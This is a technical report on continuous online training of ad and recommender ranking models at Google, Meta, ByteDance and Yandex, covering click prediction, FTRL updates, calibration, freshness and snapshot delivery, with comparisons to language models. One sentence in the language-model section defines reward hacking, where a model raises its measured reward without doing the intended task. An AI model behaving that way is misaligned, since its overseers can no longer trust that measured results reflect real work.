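# Continuous Online Training in Recommender and Advertising Systems, and What It Teaches About Language Models

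## How a ranking model learns from clicks while in use

Recommender systems choose what a website or app shows each user, such as the next video or the order of posts. Advertising systems do the same for ads, with an auction added. Both rely on a ranking model, which scores candidate items (ads, videos, posts) by how likely a user is to respond to them. Many companies keep training these models on new data as it arrives, while the models are in use, which engineers call online training. What users click on or ignore changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) a day, an hour or a minute later.

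The practice developed around advertising, where small errors cost money. Online advertisers typically pay only for measurable responses, such as clicks, so the platform has to predict how likely a user is to click each ad. Facebook had more than 750 million daily users and a million active advertisers when its engineers published *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google's search ads model was making many billions of predictions a day.

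### From one impression to new parameters

When someone types "yarn for sale" into a search engine, the system has too many ads to score them all, so it narrows the field first. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* divides the work into candidate generation, which cuts a huge stock down to a short list, then scoring, then re-ranking, which adjusts the order for considerations such as variety. In search advertising, the short list comes from matching the query against keywords advertisers have chosen. The ranking model then estimates the probability that this user will click each ad on the list if it appears. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to determine which ads appear, in what order and at what price.

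A yarn shop's ad wins a place on the page. Each showing of one item to one user, such as this ad, is called an impression. The system records whether the user clicks as a label, 1 for a click and 0 for none, and the model learns to predict this label in training. The click-through rate, or CTR, is the share of impressions that users click.

To learn from a user's action, a ranking model needs the input features behind the prediction. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, explains that user actions and features arrive in two separate streams with no guaranteed order. A joining program pairs them using a unique key for each request. Some outcomes arrive late, such as purchases made days after a user sees an item, and a non-click produces no signal at all, so engineers have to decide how long to wait before recording a negative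 label.

The joined example goes to a training process, which adjusts the model's parameters and sends them to the machines that answer requests. ByteDance sends out the changed parameters about once a minute. The next search for yarn then uses the updated model. A model's freshness is how little time passes between a user's action and its effect on the model in service. One drawback is that the model's choices determine the data it is next trained on, since only ads that appear can collect clicks. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

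### One update, with numbers

The simplest model that works this way is logistic regression, which Google used for its search ads in 2013. Every feature has a single number attached to it, its weight. A feature might be this particular ad, or a certain word in the query. There can be billions of features, but McMahan and colleagues note that a typical example has only a few hundred with a value other than zero. The model multiplies each feature's value xᵢ by its weight wᵢ, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability p:

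p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Once the label y is in, the logistic loss (or log loss) measures how bad the prediction was:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

After a click, only the first term of the loss counts, and it is large if the model predicted a low probability of a click. Training reduces the loss by using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For weight i, the gradient is (p − y)xᵢ, the prediction minus the label, times the feature's value. Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient, and the learning rate controls the size of the step.

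Suppose an example has just two active features, each with the value 1: the user, with a weight of −0.5, and the ad, with a weight of −1.5. The score is −2.0, and the predicted chance of a click is 11.9%. The user clicks, so the label is 1 and the prediction minus the label is 0.119 − 1 = −0.881. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.088. The new score is about −1.824, and if the same user sees the same ad again, the model predicts a 13.9% chance of a click.

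If the user had not clicked, each weight would have fallen by only 0.012 and the next prediction would have been 11.7%. A click moves the weights about seven times as far as a non-click does, but if the true click rate is 11.9%, non-clicks are about seven times as common as clicks. The increases and decreases therefore cancel on average, and the prediction stays near the true rate.

The weights for other users and other ads don't change, because their features are zero in this example and so their gradients are zero. The update still slightly raises the estimate for anyone else who might see this ad, because the ad's weight is shared across users.

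More recent ranking models replace the single weight with a learned list of numbers, and an embedding table stores one list for each user, item or other category. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes a later Google model that looks up the list for each feature, joins the lists end to end and passes them through several neural network layers to produce the click probability. The loss is still the logistic loss, and the error at the output is still the prediction minus the label. Training works backwards from that error to compute a gradient for every learned number used in the prediction.

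This gives the model two kinds of parameters. Sparse parameters are the entries in the embedding tables, and each example uses and changes only a few of them. Dense parameters are the network weights, which every example uses and changes. ByteDance's models are usually several terabytes in size, and most of that is sparse parameters.

### Order and calibration

A common metric for such models is AUC, the chance that the model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. But AUC measures only the order of the scores, and an auction also uses their values.

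Anil and colleagues give the yarn query as an example, with estimated click chances of 15.3% for one shop and 10.4% for another. Suppose, with invented bids and a simplified auction, that the ad with the highest bid times click chance wins. If the first shop bids $1.00 per click and the second bids $1.60, showing their ads is worth 15.3 and 16.6 cents, so the second shop should win. If the model overstates the first shop's click chance by a tenth, the two click chances are still in the right order, but the first shop's ad appears to be worth 16.8 cents and wrongly wins the auction.

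Advertising systems need calibrated predictions, meaning that predicted click rates match observed ones. Among impressions where the model predicted a 5% chance of a click, about 5% should end in one. McMahan and colleagues want this to hold across many slices of the data as well as overall. Calibration matters even more because an ads system can often show no ad, so it has to judge whether any candidate is worth the space.

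This is why *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Russian company Yandex, uses a metric based on log loss instead of AUC. Log loss penalises a miscalibrated prediction even when the order is right. But the best achievable log loss depends on the click rate, from about 0.69 where users click half the time to 0.10 where they click 2% of the time. Engineers therefore often divide a model's log loss by that of a model that always predicts the average click rate. The result is called normalized entropy, and lower is better.

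### Why fresh data is worth having

The alternative to online training is batch training, in which a model trains on a stored dataset and then stays fixed until the next run. Companies often combine the two. ByteDance's engineers run batch training over historical data when they change a model's design, then switch to online training once the model is in service. Google's search ads model trains in one pass through its click log in time order, which allows engineers to test it on each new example just before training on it, a method called progressive validation.

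The pattern that a ranking model is trying to predict changes over time as users' responses change, which is called concept drift. Without it, a large enough stored dataset would work nearly as well as new clicks for everything already in the dataset. Anil and colleagues give the example of the yarn shop, whose 15.3% isn't fixed the way a correct translation is. Liu and colleagues go further, writing that visual and linguistic patterns barely develop over centuries while a user's interests can shift within a minute. That is surely too strong for language, since people want a chatbot to know about last month, but users' interests do change faster.

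*Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) measures how fast the data changes on an industrial platform. It compares the mix of items that users interacted with each day with the mix on a fixed reference day, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence rose throughout the period without levelling off, and old patterns did not return. This is a change in what people were looking at, which a model could in principle handle without losing accuracy.

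Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy more cleanly in *X-split Argus*, using a model that ranks ads in real-time auctions. They froze a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, and tested it on days that began between zero and four days after its last training example. Its advantage over the existing production system, measured in normalized entropy, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The new model's advantage in the main offline comparison was 0.81%, so it could lose most of that in a couple of weeks without retraining if the decline continued at the same rate, though four days of data cannot establish that it would. The team now retrains the model every day on the latest three days of clicks. They suspect that online updates would gain more, but they have not reported a test.

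### Weights, inputs and memory

Ploshkin and colleagues kept every user's click history up to date during that experiment, but the frozen model still fell behind. This matters because people use "the system learns from you" to mean several different things.

A prediction depends on the inputs x and the weights w. If a user clicks on three ads for tents, an input feature such as "camping ads clicked today" goes from 0 to 3, and the predictions for that user change immediately, even though the weights stay the same. Updating the weights changes how the model treats a given input, such as how strongly three camping clicks count in favour of a sleeping bag, for every user with similar inputs.

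Memory, or context, gives the model more input without changing its weights. The system stores something about the user, such as a summary of past behaviour or, for a chatbot, notes from earlier conversations, and supplies it to the model with each new request. An engineer can delete a bad note to remove its effect, but a bad weight update can't be deleted in the same way, so engineers usually go back to an earlier checkpoint.

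Yandex's system has both kinds of staleness, and Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured them separately. A large model condenses each user's long history into a stored summary, which a smaller model combines with the user's latest actions. Five-day-old summaries lowered the paper's metric by 0.38 points, compared with the 11.7 points that the deployed design gains on desktop search ads. A six-month-old checkpoint of the summarising model lowered it by 3.40 points. These figures support the claim that fresh inputs don't make up for old weights. The researchers conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries, but that is hard to infer from these two numbers alone. Six months is about 36 times as long as five days, and the old summaries lowered the metric more per day of age.

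### How language models usually reach the public

Developers of large language models first pretrain a network on an enormous body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The gradient at the output is again prediction minus label, but with many thousands of possible tokens in place of click and no click. Developers then train the model further on example conversations before using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on people's preferences, or a set of tests that code must pass. Developers often use on-policy data for this stage, meaning data produced by the same version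 of the model that they are training. A persistent problem is reward hacking, in which the model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Language model companies then pick a checkpoint, test it and release it, and the conversations people have with it don't change its weights. Anthropic tells developers that it does not change the weights behind an existing model name, and that an updated version gets a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise offers snapshots that let developers keep using one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. But OpenAI does change the model behind some names. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer snapshot on November 24 and will keep updating it regularly, and in May OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it. Replacing one snapshot with another is still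 very different from training on each day's clicks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, comes much closer by updating models several times a day based on users' reactions.

Ranking models have been trained this way for more than a decade, and their engineers have published a good deal about the gains and the failures. This report examines which of those engineering lessons and failure modes carry over to large language models, and on what evidence. The arithmetic above suggests one difference. The click changed two weights, so a mistaken label would mainly have hurt predictions for one user and one ad. Nearly all of a language model's parameters are dense, so an update from one person's reaction changes weights that everyone else's answers depend on.

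## Google's search ads model: one pass through the click log

Google's engineers have published enough about their ads models for readers to follow the training over more than a decade. McMahan and colleagues described the search ads model of 2013, a logistic regression with billions of weights. By 2022, according to Anil and colleagues, it was a neural network that trained on more than a hundred billion examples and handled well over 100,000 requests a second. Neither model is current. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) is the latest account of the training infrastructure. It describes a shared platform that trains thousands of Google's ads models every year, so its figures are not specific to search ads.

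Training in a single pass through the log, in time order, has lasted longer than the logistic regression model. In December 2025, *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training*, by Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues, still described online training as a common strategy for recommendation and ads models. They tested their method on a working ads system.

### Gradient descent that leaves exact zeros

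In 2013 Google copied each trained model to many data centres, and each copy had to store every weight that wasn't exactly zero. The ordinary update is w ← w − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g the gradient. Engineers can add an L1 penalty, which adds λ₁ times the absolute size of every weight to the loss. This pulls the weights towards zero, but plain gradient steps almost never make them exactly zero.

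Google's solution was an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal, for "follow the (proximally) regularised leader". After each example it chooses the new weights by solving a small minimisation problem:

wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimises G·w + ½ Σₛ σₛ‖w − wₛ‖² + λ₁‖w‖₁

G is the sum of all gradients so far, so the first term favours weights that would have reduced past losses. The second term keeps the new weights close to the earlier ones, w₁ to wₜ. The σₛ set how strongly each earlier set of weights counts, and they add up to 1/η. The third term is the L1 penalty.

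This looks as if the system would have to remember every past set of weights. In fact one number per weight is enough, z = G − Σₛ σₛwₛ, taken separately for each weight. Multiplying out the square leaves zw + w²/(2η) + λ₁|w| to minimise, and the answer is:

w = 0, if |z| ≤ λ₁

w = −η(z − sgn(z)λ₁), otherwise

where sgn(z) is 1 if z is positive and −1 if it is negative. To process an example, the training program works out w from z for the few hundred active features, makes its prediction, receives the label and computes g. It then updates z ← z + g − σw, where σ is the amount by which this example raised 1/η. Without the penalty (λ₁ = 0) the procedure gives exactly the same weights as gradient descent.

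Suppose an ad is new, and the model's other features always predict a 5% chance of a click. As long as the ad's own weight is zero, its z is the number of predicted clicks minus the number of actual clicks. After twenty impressions and one click, z is 20 × 0.05 − 1 = 0. With λ₁ = 1, the weight has stayed at zero throughout, which is reasonable because users clicked on the ad as often as the other features predicted. If users instead click on its first two impressions, z is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9. This exceeds λ₁ in magnitude, so the ad gets a weight of 0.9η.

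McMahan and colleagues compared this with a cruder rule that holds a weight at zero until its feature has appeared k times and then trains it as usual. On a full-scale dataset, the cruder rule needed more than three times as many non-zero weights to reach the same accuracy. This part of the 2013 system is probably the least useful for language models, whose parameters are nearly all dense.

### A learning rate for every weight

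Textbook online gradient descent uses a single learning rate that shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the number of examples so far. McMahan and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a model that estimates the chance of heads for ten different coins. Each round, someone flips one coin, and only that coin's feature is active, so the model contains ten separate problems. Suppose that only four of the first 10,000 flips used a particular coin. The shared learning rate has fallen to 0.01, although the model has almost no data on that coin. A rate based on the coin's own flips would be 1/√4 = 0.5, fifty times as high.

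In a conference talk on the same work, McMahan and colleagues gave a more practical version, with a million examples of English queries in the United States and a hundred of Icelandic queries in Iceland. With a low learning rate, the model never converges for Iceland, and with a high one, it swings wildly for the United States. A rate in between still works less well than a separate rate for each country.

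Google therefore gave every weight (every coordinate of the weight vector) its own rate:

ηᵢ = α / (β + √(sum of the squared gradients for weight i so far))

Engineers tune α, while β is usually 1 and stops the first few steps from being too large. A weight that has received many large gradients moves slowly, and a weight with little history moves fast. To measure the effect, they trained two otherwise identical models, one with a single global rate and one with a rate per weight, and tuned α separately for each. The individual rates cut AUC loss, which is 1 minus AUC, by 11.2%. A cut of 1% counted as large. (If the AUC had been 0.80, an invented figure, it would have risen to about 0.82.)

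Nearly the same rule was still in use nine years later. Anil and colleagues found that AdaGrad, an optimiser that also divides the learning rate by the root of the summed squared gradients, worked well for their embedding tables. For the dense parameters, they took each step's direction from a more elaborate optimiser and its size from AdaGrad. AdaGrad is appealing partly because online training has no known last step. Schedules that lower the learning rate towards a planned end, such as the cosine decay common in language model pretraining, did worse.

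The rule is not well suited to concept drift, though, because the sum of squared gradients never goes down. The learning rate of a common feature can therefore only fall, and its weight adapts more slowly to changes in users' behaviour. New ads probably reduce the problem because they start with new weights and high learning rates, but a language model doesn't get new weights for a new topic.

### Leaving out most of the log

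The 2013 system made one pass through the log but trained on only part of it. Clicks are rarer than non-clicks and more informative, so the system kept every query on which a user clicked at least one ad and only a fraction r of the others. Training on this sample without correction would make the predicted click rates far too high, so the system multiplied the loss on each no-click query it kept by 1/r. If it keeps a tenth of them, each counts ten times, and on average the total loss is the same as on the full log.

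Anil and colleagues also dropped some of the examples that the model already predicted well and some of the ads so far down the page that the user had probably never seen them. Together these methods cut the data for each period to less than a quarter of its original size without a significant loss of accuracy. They avoided very small sampling rates because the resulting large weights can make training unstable.

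The correction works because Google does the sampling and knows the rate r exactly. The same arithmetic would apply to language models, but people choose when to rate a chatbot's answers, so the developer can only estimate how likely a satisfied or an annoyed user was to do so.

In some of the 2013 models, half the distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples. Storing statistics on these features wastes memory, but nobody can tell in advance which features will be this rare. Google's engineers used a Bloom filter, a compact but slightly unreliable counter, to add a feature to the model only after it had appeared more than a set number of times. With that number set at two, this saved 66% of the memory and raised AUC loss by 0.008%.

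### Testing on each example before training on it

Progressive validation adds almost no computation, since training on an example requires a prediction anyway. Google's engineers keep that prediction, compare it with the label and add up the results hour by hour. Most machine learning projects keep some data out of training so they can test the model on examples it hasn't seen. Progressive validation doesn't need this held-out set, because the model predicts each example before training on it.

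This gives the engineers far more test data, which helps them detect very small improvements. Anil and colleagues treat a 0.1% gain in their main accuracy measure as significant. The test also resembles service more closely than a random held-out set does, because a model tested on a random tenth of last month's log would be predicting Monday's clicks after training on Tuesday's.

Raw loss figures are hard to interpret because some days are harder to predict than others. Isik and colleagues show this by training five models of different designs and sizes on the same 24-day stream of public data from Criteo, an advertising company. The models' losses rose and fell together, by much more than they differed from one another, so subtracting the loss of one reference model removes most of the variation. In 2013, McMahan and colleagues had already reported only changes relative to a baseline, measured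 on exactly the same examples. They also broke the results down by country, query topic and page layout, since a small overall gain can hide worse predictions in one country.

Engineers use the same method to choose the next model. A model in service keeps updating its parameters, but changing the architecture or training settings requires a new model. Engineers train the candidates on the historical log in its original order, which Isik and colleagues call backtesting, and compare their progressive losses. This takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. Isik and colleagues stop the weak ones early and forecast how the rest would finish, which cut the computation for a search on the Criteo data by a factor of up to ten. On an industrial ads system with about a hundred times as much data, a simpler version without the advanced forecasts cut it by up to half.

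Anil and colleagues train smaller models to match the predictions of a large "teacher" model as well as the clicks. Here too, they record each prediction before the teacher trains on that example, so the prediction can't simply repeat a memorised label.

Among language models, progressive validation is much better suited to those that predict users' ratings than to those that write the replies. Engineers can test a candidate ad-ranking model on any old log, because the log records both the ad and the user's response, whichever model chose the ad. But a chatbot writes its own answers, so if a new version would have answered differently, a thumbs-up for the old answer is weak evidence about the new one.

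### Calibration and the price of a click

Even a model with a good average loss can be consistently too high or too low on some slice of the data. The assumptions behind the model may be wrong, or some feature that matters may be missing when it makes its prediction. In 2013 Google dealt with this by adding a calibration layer, a correction that takes the model's prediction p and returns an adjusted one, τ(p). The simplest version is

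τ(p) = γp^κ

Engineers fit γ and κ to past predictions and observed click rates. γ scales all predictions up or down, and κ lets high and low predictions get different corrections. McMahan and colleagues got better results with a piecewise linear correction, which considerably reduced the error at both ends of the range. The only condition is that τ never decreases as p rises, so that the correction can't reverse the order of two predictions.

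The accuracy of the click estimates affects the auction's prices as well as its winners. In the yarn shop example, the two shops have click chances of 15.3% and 10.4% and bid $1.00 and $1.60, so the second shop wins. If the price is the lowest bid that would still have won, the second shop pays $1.00 × 15.3 / 10.4, or $1.47 per click. If the model overstates the first shop's click chance by 5%, the second shop still wins but pays $1.54, and neither shop could tell that an error had raised the price. Anil and colleagues point out that an ad that rarely appears in first position may still set the price for one that often does, so the auction relies on estimates based on little data.

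McMahan and colleagues write that, without strong extra assumptions, the feedback loop makes it impossible to guarantee in theory how their calibration layer will behave. The correction is based on ads that won earlier auctions. Applying it changes which ads win, and the new winners' predictions may be biased by a different amount. If the layer lowers all predictions for some group of ads, those that still appear will tend to be the ones with the highest predictions. Some of those predictions will be too high by chance, and the old correction will be too small for them. In practice the engineers could keep measuring and refitting, and they report that the layer reduced bias, but they had no proof that this process converges.

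By 2022 calibration had become part of training itself. Anil and colleagues had added a second loss that rewards the model for ranking clicked ads above unclicked ones. This loss improved accuracy by 0.81%, the largest gain among the techniques they list, but it doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. To compensate, they added what they call bias constraints. For each chosen slice of the data, such as all examples with a predicted click rate in a certain range, training also penalises the square of the average difference between label and prediction. This cut the variation in bias across such ranges by more than half. The slices can also come from experiments in which Google randomised what users saw. Such data avoids part of the feedback problem, because the model's own predictions did not determine what was shown.

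### Same training, different model

Neural networks brought a problem that logistic regression had largely avoided. If engineers train the same network twice, with the same design, settings and data, they get two models that are equally accurate on average but disagree about individual ads. Anil and colleagues call this irreproducibility. They measure it by the relative prediction difference between the two models, averaged over M examples:

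PD = (1/M) Σ |p₁ − p₂| / ((p₁ + p₂)/2)

For deep networks, two models' predictions for the same ad can differ by as much as 20% on average, which is the gap between 9% and 11%. Many individual predictions will be further apart. The causes include random initial weights, the unpredictable order of operations when thousands of processors work in parallel, and rounding errors. Small deviations early in training can lead to very different models.

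Progressive validation can miss this entirely. On the Criteo data, Isik and colleagues found that changing the random starting point typically moved a model's average metrics by only about 0.1%, which doesn't show how much individual predictions may have changed. After deployment, each model selects different ads, which become its later training data, so the two models drift further apart. An experimental model may beat the current one in testing and then lose its advantage when engineers retrain it for service.

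Anil and colleagues illustrate this with two models of the same design. Model A has trained on many examples in which ads with high click rates appeared high on the page, and it attributes those rates mostly to position. Model B happened to start with the few examples in which such ads appeared low on the page, and it correctly attributes the rates to something else, such as the ad's relevance to the query. Both predict the same click rates for these ads. Once deployed, however, model A undervalues good ads in lower positions and will probably show fewer of them, so it collects fewer of the examples that could correct it. Anil and colleagues call this the problem of credit attribution.

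Many of the obvious remedies either didn't reduce the difference between the two models or lowered accuracy. These included starting both models from the same random numbers, adding regularisation and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Starting a new model from an old model's weights would make the two more alike, but it might also tie the new one to a bad solution.

Averaging the predictions of three copies of the model, each with a different random start, reduced the difference from 17% to 12%. Anti-distillation, which trains the copies to differ from one another so that more of their errors cancel, reduced it to 10% with no loss of accuracy. But three copies are a burden to maintain, and in this system they were less accurate than a single network that used the same total compute.

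Google was able to return to a single network by changing one function. Most neural networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and sharp corners like this create more separate solutions that training can reach. Google replaced ReLU with SmeLU, which is the same except within a distance β of zero, where the curve (z + β)²/(4β) smoothly joins the two straight parts. A single network with SmeLU had a difference of less than 10% and was also 0.1% more accurate.

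Even a 10% error matters in an auction, where it was enough to give the wrong yarn shop the top place. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce the effects of such errors by applying bias constraints to unusual cases, such as ads with high click rates that had appeared at the bottom of the page. Those cases would have corrected model A. When they trained the model twice and deployed both versions, the constraints reduced the difference in how many ads appeared above the search results by 85%, while raising the loss by only 0.03%. The predictions were no more reproducible than before, but the system as a whole behaved more consistently, and half as many copies gave the same stability.

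A language model that trains on reactions to its own replies also affects what data it trains on later, so two runs from the same starting point could diverge in the same way. Google's measurements don't show how far they would diverge, because they come from networks that see each example once and consist mostly of sparse parameters.

### Catching up and keeping up

The platform that Kurian and colleagues describe trains a model in two phases. In initial training, the model learns from the historical log, which can run to petabytes of data. Engineers are waiting for the result, so the platform typically uses 64 to 256 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and finishes in a couple of days. Once the model has seen everything up to the present, it enters "caught-up" training and learns only from new events, which can't arrive faster than people click. One to four chips are typically enough for this phase.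 If a model used 128 chips for two days of initial training and two chips after that, caught-up training would take 128 days to use as much computing as initial training did.

Each chip in the main tests had 32 gigabytes of fast memory, and the embedding tables can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. During initial training, the tables fit across all the chips together. The smaller machine used for caught-up training often has too little memory for them, so they have to move to ordinary servers. The chips then fetch and update entries over the network, which can slow training considerably.

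Recent data may also still change, for instance when spam detection runs late and alters an event that has already arrived. During initial training, thousands of models share one service that converts raw logs into numerical inputs, and each stored result serves 22 models on average. That service can't handle events that may still change, so each model that has caught up to recent data has to prepare its own inputs. Kurian and colleagues would like to extend the sharing to recent data, but they note that one fault could then affect all the models that bring in the most revenue.

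The second phase needs only one to four chips because these models have relatively few dense parameters. The five that Kurian and colleagues studied, which account for more than half of the platform's production workload, have between 50 million and 300 million each. Large language models have many times more and need a large group of chips just to hold the weights during training. Dividing the work into a fast phase and a slow one would make sense for them too, but the second phase would need more than four chips.

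Training proceeds in cycles, which might last an hour each. A controller program hands out batches of events, either new ones or earlier ones whose labels have changed. At the end of the cycle, it makes every part of the system finish its outstanding work and stop before saving a checkpoint. If any part has failed, the controller saves nothing, and the next cycle starts from the last complete checkpoint and trains on the failed cycle's data again. Each batch therefore affects the model exactly once. If the system restarted only the failed machine and carried on, some clicks might count twice and others not at all, and it would be hard to find out which.

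Interruptions are routine because caught-up models train for months in data centres that they share with more urgent work. The platform sends a warning before it takes a machine away, and the controller tries to end the cycle early and save its progress. This works for 61% of interrupted cycles, and the rest have to repeat their work. The platform also pauses models whose training has diverged. But going back to the most recent checkpoint doesn't help if it contains the effects of an hour of bad data, which can happen even when the checkpoint is complete and consistent.

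## Meta's ranking models: cutting the delay from days to a minute

Once Google's models have caught up, they learn from each click soon after it happens, but this affects users only when the new parameters reach the machines that answer their requests. Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, has described in detail how it shortened this last step. Its engineers began by measuring how much harm the delay did when it was still a day or more.

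### What old training data cost in 2014

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the next six days. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew. Training daily instead of weekly lowered normalized entropy by about 1%.

Written out for N impressions with an average click rate of p̄, normalized entropy (NE) is:

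NE = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] / −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)]

An NE of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average click rate. If users click on 2% of impressions, the denominator of NE is 0.098. A model with an average log loss of 0.0784 then has an NE of 0.80, and a 1% improvement takes it to 0.792. Even much smaller changes matter to Meta. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the company later required its methods for saving and compressing models to lose less than 0.01%.

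Retraining the whole model every day was slow in 2014. The model's first part was a set of boosted decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Each tree used a series of yes-or-no tests on an impression's features to assign the impression to one of its leaves. The second part was a logistic regression with one weight for every leaf of every tree. To make a prediction, it added up the weights of the leaves the impression had been assigned to. The combination was about 3% better than either part alone.

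Building hundreds of trees from hundreds of millions of examples could take more than 24 hours on a single processor core, or a few hours on a large machine. The logistic regression needed only a small update after each example. So the engineers proposed rebuilding the trees every day or two and training the logistic regression online, in close to real time. They compared five ways of setting its learning rate, and the one Google used, which gives each weight its own rate, worked best.

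### The online joiner, and what happens when clicks stop arriving

Training the linear layer in real time required a live supply of labelled examples, so the engineers built an experimental system called the online joiner. Like ByteDance's later joining program, it matches a stream of clicks to a stream of impressions by request ID. It holds each impression in a queue for a waiting period and changes the label to 1 if a matching click arrives. When the period ends, it sends the impression to the trainer, labelled as a non-click if no click has arrived.

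A long wait delays training and uses more memory. A short one turns late clicks into false non-clicks, which makes the click rate in the training data too low. Facebook's engineers found that a manageable wait kept this error to a fraction of a per cent, and they could measure it and correct for it. (Twitter's engineers later tried training before the click arrives.)

The joiner can't distinguish an ad the user ignored from one whose click record went missing. If a fault in the data infrastructure stops the click stream, the joiner labels every impression as a non-click, and training on those labels pushes the model's predictions towards zero. The auction then undervalues every ad, and fewer may appear. In the earlier example with two active features, the model predicted an 11.9% chance of a click. A hundred false non-clicks with the same two features would lower that to about 3.7%.

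Progressive validation would not help here, because it would test the predictions against the same false labels. Low predictions score well when clicks are missing from the data, so the log loss would improve while the model got worse. The safeguard suggested in 2014 automatically disconnects the trainer from the joiner if the distribution of the training data changes abruptly. The model then becomes somewhat stale, which is much less harmful than learning that nobody clicks. This check could still miss a gradual loss of clicks.

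The same weakness affects any system that treats the absence of a reaction as a label. For example, if a chatbot developer counted every conversation without a complaint as a success, a broken complaint button would cause failed conversations to be counted as successes.

### Full snapshots: from six hours to one

By 2021 Meta's trainers were running continuously, and much of the delay came from delivering new parameters to the machines that answer requests, which Meta calls predictors. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how the company reduced this delay over the next few years. At first, a separate service took a checkpoint every few hours and turned it into a snapshot, a complete copy of the model prepared for answering requests. Control software then signaled the predictors to load it. A predictor could not answer requests while loading, so Meta kept spare capacity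 and updated the machines in turns. New parameters took about three to six hours to reach users.

Some improvements were fairly easy. Predictors began passing pieces of a snapshot to other predictors nearby, the training system began preparing snapshots while it saved checkpoints, and engineers made the snapshots smaller. These changes cut the delay to one or two hours for some critical models of a few hundred gigabytes. But over the same few years, models grew from hundreds of gigabytes to tens of terabytes, and Meta has to distribute them to dozens of regions around the world.

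Matam and colleagues found that, after such a delay of seven hours, one of Meta's largest models was more than 0.6% less accurate than a fully up-to-date copy. This decline looks much faster than the one in 2014, when accuracy was about 1% worse after a week's delay than after a day's, but the earliest 2014 test used data from the day after training, so it could not show how much accuracy the model lost in the first few hours. The newer model also has embeddings for individual users and videos, which probably go out of date sooner than general patterns do.

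Other companies may gain much less from this kind of speed, since the frozen Yandex model lost its advantage far more slowly.

### Why old and new weights could mix

Loading a complete snapshot before using it guarantees that every parameter comes from the same moment in training. Meta found that many of its recommendation models work without this guarantee and benefit more from fresh parameters than from consistent ones. A predictor can therefore replace parameters one group at a time while it keeps answering requests. For a while, its predictions use a mix of new parameters and ones that are hours old.

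Matam and colleagues tested models at different points in such an update. Replacing 30% of the weights gave about 54% of the full update's accuracy gain, and replacing 70% gave about 94%. A partly updated model was thus better than the old one, and Meta no longer needed spare machines for loading.

The likely reason is that embedding tables make up more than 99% of the model, and each prediction uses only a few of their rows. Two versions a few hours apart have similar dense layers, and a newly trained row for an ad is useful even if the user's row is older. The experiment provides little evidence about large language models, whose parameters are nearly all dense.

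Once mixing old and new parameters was acceptable, Meta could leave some parameters old for longer. It began publishing "delta" updates, each containing only part of the model, every 15 minutes, and continued to replace the whole model about every two hours. Engineers could choose to send only the most important 10% of parameters. The delay fell to about 10–30 minutes.

### QuickUpdate: choosing which rows to send

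Matam and colleagues studied a model in which 58% of the parameters changed within ten minutes. Sending all the changed parameters every ten minutes would take about three and a half times as much bandwidth as sending the complete model once an hour.

The QuickUpdate system sends the dense layers in full, because they are small, but only selected rows of the embedding tables. To rank the rows, it uses the running record of each parameter's squared gradients that the optimiser, like Google's, already keeps. QuickUpdate averages this record over each row and measures how much the average has changed since the previous update.

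Choosing rows by their recent change worked better than choosing them by their total value. In one experiment, the engineers published a full snapshot, trained for another hour and then sent 10% of the rows. Sending the rows with the largest recent changes gave the served model all of the accuracy gain of a full update, while sending the rows with the largest total values gave it 70%. A row that was busy last month can have a large total even if it has hardly changed today. Measuring change since the previous update also worked better than measuring it since the last full snapshot, recovering 99% of the gain instead of 96%.

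The rows that QuickUpdate leaves out become stale, so the system still needs a full snapshot from time to time. The engineers allowed NE to be at most 0.01% worse than a fully fresh model's. Updates of 10% stayed well within this limit for ten hours, and updates of 5% stayed within it for just over six. Updates of 1% left out too many important rows. The default became a 5% update every ten minutes and a full snapshot every six hours.

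On average, this sends 43.6% of the model's size per hour. Sending a full snapshot every hour would send 100% and leave the model staler. Sending one every ten minutes would give similar accuracy but send 600%, so QuickUpdate needs less than a thirteenth of that bandwidth.

Over six hours, the 5% updates reached only 7.3% of all rows, because the system kept choosing the same ones. They also missed 30% of the rows the engineers had identified as important, apparently with little effect on average accuracy. Each full snapshot leaves out rows that have received almost no training signal, which can halve the size of the tables. If one of these rows becomes important an hour later, the serving machines don't get it until the next full snapshot. Leaving these rows out also had a negligible effect on average NE, but an average over all impressions can hide poor predictions for a small group, such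 as people returning after a long absence.

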